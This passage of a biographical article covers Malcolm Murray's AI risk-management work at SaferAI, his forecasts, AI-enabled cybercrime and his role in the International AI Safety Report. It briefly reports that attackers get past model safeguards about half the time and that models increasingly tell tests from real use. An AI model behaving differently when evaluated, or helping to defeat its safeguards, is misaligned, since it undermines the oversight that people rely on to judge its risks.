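The researchers assume that attackers have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Both assumptions make the harm look larger. But the method handles rare, extremely costly attacks badly and leaves out entirely new kinds of attack, which makes the harm look smaller. The uncertainty grew with the AI's abilities in almost every scenario. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

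### Early nuclear studies and false precision

Publishing the figures may do harm if they are too uncertain to use, because a dollar amount looks more reliable than the guesses behind it. Murray and colleagues reply that exact figures let other experts see precisely where they disagree, and that the nuclear power and aviation industries took decades to refine their methods.

SaferAI often compares its work with WASH-1400, a 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that made the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the study, and the commission withdrew part of its support in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the major disasters regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident later in 1979 began with such failures.

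The comparison is a fair defence of publishing early, imperfect work, but it gives less reason to expect that the AI estimates will become accurate. Engineers can test a pump thousands of times to see how often it fails, and, unlike criminals and defenders, the pump doesn't change its behaviour in response. SaferAI also hasn't yet checked its risk models against data on real attacks.

AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, recommends numerical estimates where possible, but says that the margins of error are unacceptably large for some risks. It suggests using detailed scenarios for those instead.

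In December 2025, Murray and colleagues thought their method could also cover chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. SaferAI has since begun applying it to those weapons and is looking for better evidence than two cybersecurity tests provide, including records of real incidents. For loss of control, it has chosen a different approach that relies less on numbers.

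## Public arguments, international work and present role

In July 2024 Murray began writing columns for 3 Quarks Daily, a web magazine about science, politics and the arts. He reposts columns in his newsletter, whose subjects include AI regulation, Donald Trump's second election and the straw men in the debate over AI risk. The columns are looser and more opinionated than SaferAI's papers, and the views in them sometimes differ from those in the papers.

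### What AI developers could borrow

In the AI Frontiers article *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), Murray called the big developers' frontier safety frameworks a good first step, but thought the companies had written them without drawing on other industries. As a result, developers confusingly do risk assessment under new names such as "evaluations" and "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. More seriously, some safety practices don't match the level of risk, or have nothing to do with it.

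He blames this partly on engineers who start with the technology and never work out a full scenario of how harm would happen. They may underestimate a risk by ignoring what a criminal stands to gain, or overestimate it by ignoring how slowly society changes. Murray also thinks people confuse the problem of explaining how an AI model works inside, which nobody can fully do, with the problem of managing its risks, which need not be as technical.

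Murray accepts that no other field has all of AI's difficulties at once. His solution is to look for a field that has dealt with each of them:

| Difficulty with AI risk | Field | What it does | Use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| It changes quickly | Finance | Gives each type of risk one owner, and the owners meet regularly | Separate owners for malware, discrimination, unemployment and so on |
| It often involves an adversary | Cybersecurity | Analyses the attacker and the defences separately, in a method called FAIR | An analysis of the model, its tools, its users, its safeguards and the paths to harm |
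| It is broad and complex | Enterprise risk management | Uses both internal and external auditors | Firms that test models could also audit how developers manage risk |
| It falls on society, not only on the company | Environmental risk | Weighs several types of harm and evidence together | One assessment covering people, property and the economy |

A developer could adopt the first of these almost immediately, since it requires only a list of names and a regular meeting. The third comes directly from Murray's years at Gartner.

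Murray writes that slow-changing industries, such as nuclear power, are probably the wrong place to look. This is odd because Campos and colleagues, including Murray, had borrowed from nuclear power only two months before, and SaferAI still defends its risk models by comparing them with an early reactor study. Perhaps a developer can copy how nuclear engineers reason about rare accidents without having their data on pumps and valves, but Murray doesn't draw that distinction in the article.

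Critics of this approach think AI is too different for the borrowing to work. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Its *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* grants that clever people can list worrying scenarios and warning signs for each, but says the list will be incomplete "in potentially fatal ways" because a system that surpasses humans may do things nobody could have expected. Assigning an owner to every known risk would not address the unforeseen ones.

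Murray addresses the difficulties one at a time, which leaves open whether the methods still work when the difficulties occur together. A bank's risk committee can respond quickly to a trading loss, and the bank usually survives to learn from it, but society might not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic. Still, MIRI's objection applies much more strongly to loss of control over AI than to fraud or ransomware, where the criminals and their methods are familiar.

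Some doubts come from within the risk profession. In July 2026 GARP, an association of financial risk managers, published an article that calls it "structurally flawed" to treat AI as one more risk with its own scenarios and controls. According to the article, AI worsens every other category of risk at once, for instance by speeding up an attack on a supplier or hiding where a payment came from. That is a good reason for a company to do more than list AI as a separate risk, but it is a weaker objection to enterprise risk management, which exists partly to look across the categories.

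### Prediction and forecasting

In 2024 investors such as Andreessen Horowitz said that AI progress was hitting a wall. In December OpenAI presented o3, a model that broke records on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. Murray responded with a column, "o3 and the Death of Prediction", and used the subtitle "Oops." when he later reposted it.

People had spent years trying to predict when AI would write a best-selling novel or win a mathematics competition. Murray thought they should stop trying because, in his view, o3 showed that AI would keep advancing in ways nobody could predict. *Beyond prediction* (2025), a reply on the blog New Savanna, quotes the main passages of his argument.

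Murray uses *prediction* to mean a pundit's guess, and *forecasting* to mean starting from a base rate (how often similar things have happened before), adjusting it for clear current trends and ending with a probability. He thinks forecasting can still be very accurate, at least a few years ahead. In 2026 he gave Good Judgment two examples of bad predictions. Researchers in the 1950s expected to solve artificial general intelligence in a summer, and in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would fully replace them within five years.

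Good forecasting methods can still give bad answers, especially when they rely on base rates to forecast something that has never happened. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a 2022 tournament in which Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed. Murray recommends both these forecasters and the methods they used. By late 2026 their forecast looked far too low. They made it before most of the recent progress, which helps explain the low number but doesn't help anyone who relied on it.

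Murray also concluded in the column that AI safety should turn to resilience. Risk managers normally consider how likely a harm is, when it might come and how bad it would be. Murray wanted them to set aside likelihood and timing. He argued that if the impact would be large enough, society should prepare anyway, and should start now because preparation takes time.

This is sensible for measures that help against many dangers, such as backup systems for hospitals. But a policy can't rely on it alone, because almost any disaster can be made to sound large enough, and a government with a limited budget needs some idea of which disasters are more likely. SaferAI's December 2025 method, with Murray as first author, restores the probabilities.

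### A forecast for 2030

Murray made his own forecast in March 2025, in a column called "A Superforecaster's View on AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, so he split it into two questions. New Savanna's *Superforecasting the future of AI* (2025) quotes both.

Murray gave a 60 percent chance that, by the end of 2030, an AI will be able to do every digital cognitive task at least as well as the best human, and as fast and as cheaply. On AI's economic effect, he was 90 percent sure that the United States would not have a year of GDP growth of 19 percent or more by the same date.

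In the newsletter, Murray summed this up as having "countries of geniuses in data centers" by 2030 and not knowing what to do with them. He was less confident in his forecasts than this summary suggests. He gave such an AI a 60 percent chance and the economic boom a 10 percent chance, which puts the chance of the AI without the boom between 50 and 60 percent. The lower figure assumes that a boom could come only with such an AI.

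The growth test is also very demanding. The American economy usually grows by 2 or 3 percent a year, and Murray would still win the second question if AI tripled that rate. A "no" in 2030 therefore won't mean that people failed to find uses for AI.

New Savanna's author, who studied computational semantics in the 1970s and watched an earlier approach to AI collapse, objects to Murray's reasoning, which treats the path to AGI as one continuous process and so uses past progress to predict future progress. If AGI needs a different kind of technology from today's models, the trend is little help in predicting when it will arrive. An objection from the other side is that an AI able to do every digital task better than the best human could presumably also work out how companies should use it. Murray's forecast therefore depends on obstacles elsewhere, such as laws, factories and customers' habits,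 which change slowly however good the advice is.

Neither question can be answered until the end of 2030, but a yes to the first now looks more likely than it did in March 2025. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which surveys evidence up to December 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) already noted gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Models have improved greatly since, and 60 percent now looks cautious.

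Growth of 19 percent still looks remote. It is harder to judge whether people know what to do with AI. By the end of 2025, at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week, and they had adopted AI faster than the personal computer. Early evidence showed no effect on total employment, but there were signs of falling demand for junior workers in a few occupations, such as writing. Murray expected roughly this gap between AI's abilities and its effects, although it was early to look for one.

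### The missing cybercrime

In "Fermi Redux", another column from early 2025, Murray asked "Where is All the AI-Enabled Cybercrime?" The title refers to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who wondered why nobody had seen any aliens if the universe ought to be full of them.

The cybercrime appeared within months. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, reported that criminals had begun using AI to hack that summer. Legitimate researchers were showing what was possible at the same time, and seven teams in a US government contest found 54 new vulnerabilities with four hours of computing. By July 2026, according to *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) on the same blog, models could break into networks, steal data and deploy ransomware with little detailed direction.

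It is much less clear how much extra harm this has done. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the security company CrowdStrike's count that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89 percent from 2024 to 2025. Some of that rise may come from existing criminals taking up AI rather than from additional crime. CSIS thinks the urgent problem is that AI makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper. There is also no reliable total to compare with earlier years. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* surveys 27 estimates and finds that current figures range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars.

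### An index of warning signs

On 11 May 2025, Murray posted the executive summary of a proposal titled "Toward a Key Risk Indicator Index for Transformational AI". The index would presumably combine measurable warning signs to show whether AI was getting closer to transforming society.

The index would suit someone who thinks naming dates is pointless, since a government can watch for warning signs without knowing when they will appear. Its usefulness would depend largely on how it combined its indicators, because an average might mask an alarming reading on, say, biological weapons.

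### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Murray first appears in the writing group of *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a shorter update from November 2025 on safeguards and risk management. *Second Key Update* reported that the number of companies with frontier safety frameworks had more than doubled in a year, and that skilled attackers could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time given ten attempts.

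Murray, Maksym Andriushchenko and Ben Bucknall were the three chapter leads for the full report of February 2026. The report has three chapters, on capabilities, risks and risk management, but doesn't list who led which. Murray very probably led the one on risk management, given his background.

The chapter leads work with Bengio and two lead writers to direct a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The chapter leads and other writers decide which comments to act on, and governments can't overrule them. But the report makes no policy recommendations, so when writing for it Murray had to describe the state of risk management without arguing for changes.

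Bengio and colleagues, like many older standards, divide risk management into almost the same four parts as SaferAI's framework. The methods they list would be familiar to Murray's former clients: risk registers, audits, Delphi studies, and "bowtie" diagrams, which show preventive measures on one side of an accident and damage control on the other.

Their main finding is that there is little evidence on how well any of this works for AI. Companies rarely report incidents systematically, and outsiders see little of what happens inside them. Tests before release are a poor guide to how models behave in real use, partly because models have become better at distinguishing the two. A thorough search that finds no flaws doesn't show that the risk is low.

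The chapter describes frontier safety frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in use, but notes large differences between them. In the versions available in late 2025, xAI tied its safeguards to scores on public tests, while NVIDIA scored models from 1 to 5 and sent the riskiest to an independent committee. Most frameworks concentrated on weapons, hacking and AI that acts on its own, and few covered harms such as child sexual abuse material.

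Most also lacked the explicit numerical limits on risk that are normal in aviation and nuclear power, and they didn't fully follow international risk management standards. There was no established procedure for checking a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable. Laws in the European Union, South Korea and California had begun to require some of these practices, but too recently for anyone to measure the results.

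All of this supports what Murray had written in AI Frontiers, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Murray helped write the text, SaferAI was one of its civil society reviewers, and SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, reviewed it informally. Many other people also wrote and reviewed it, so it is unlikely that one organisation's view simply prevailed.

### Work with Oxford and present posts

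Murray has also contributed to two papers published by AIGI, the AI governance group at Oxford. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposed sorting AI systems into categories by expected harm. Developers would have to decide how to respond to each category before they had a dangerous model to sell.

The second paper, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), appeared on 24 February 2026, the same month as the international report. It starts from the view that risk management can help with the safety risks of general-purpose AI, then examines the problems that remain unsolved. Murray is the second-last of 29 authors, so his share of the work may have been small. The others include Henry Papadatos, his regular co-author at SaferAI, and several people who also worked on the international report.

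Murray's main post in late 2026 is still at SaferAI. The most recent official document to list him there is the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (July 2026), part of an international effort to agree on priorities for AI safety research. In the interview earlier that year, Good Judgment listed him as Research Lead at SaferAI, a research affiliate of GovAI and a chapter lead for the International AI Safety Report. He works from Abu Dhabi.
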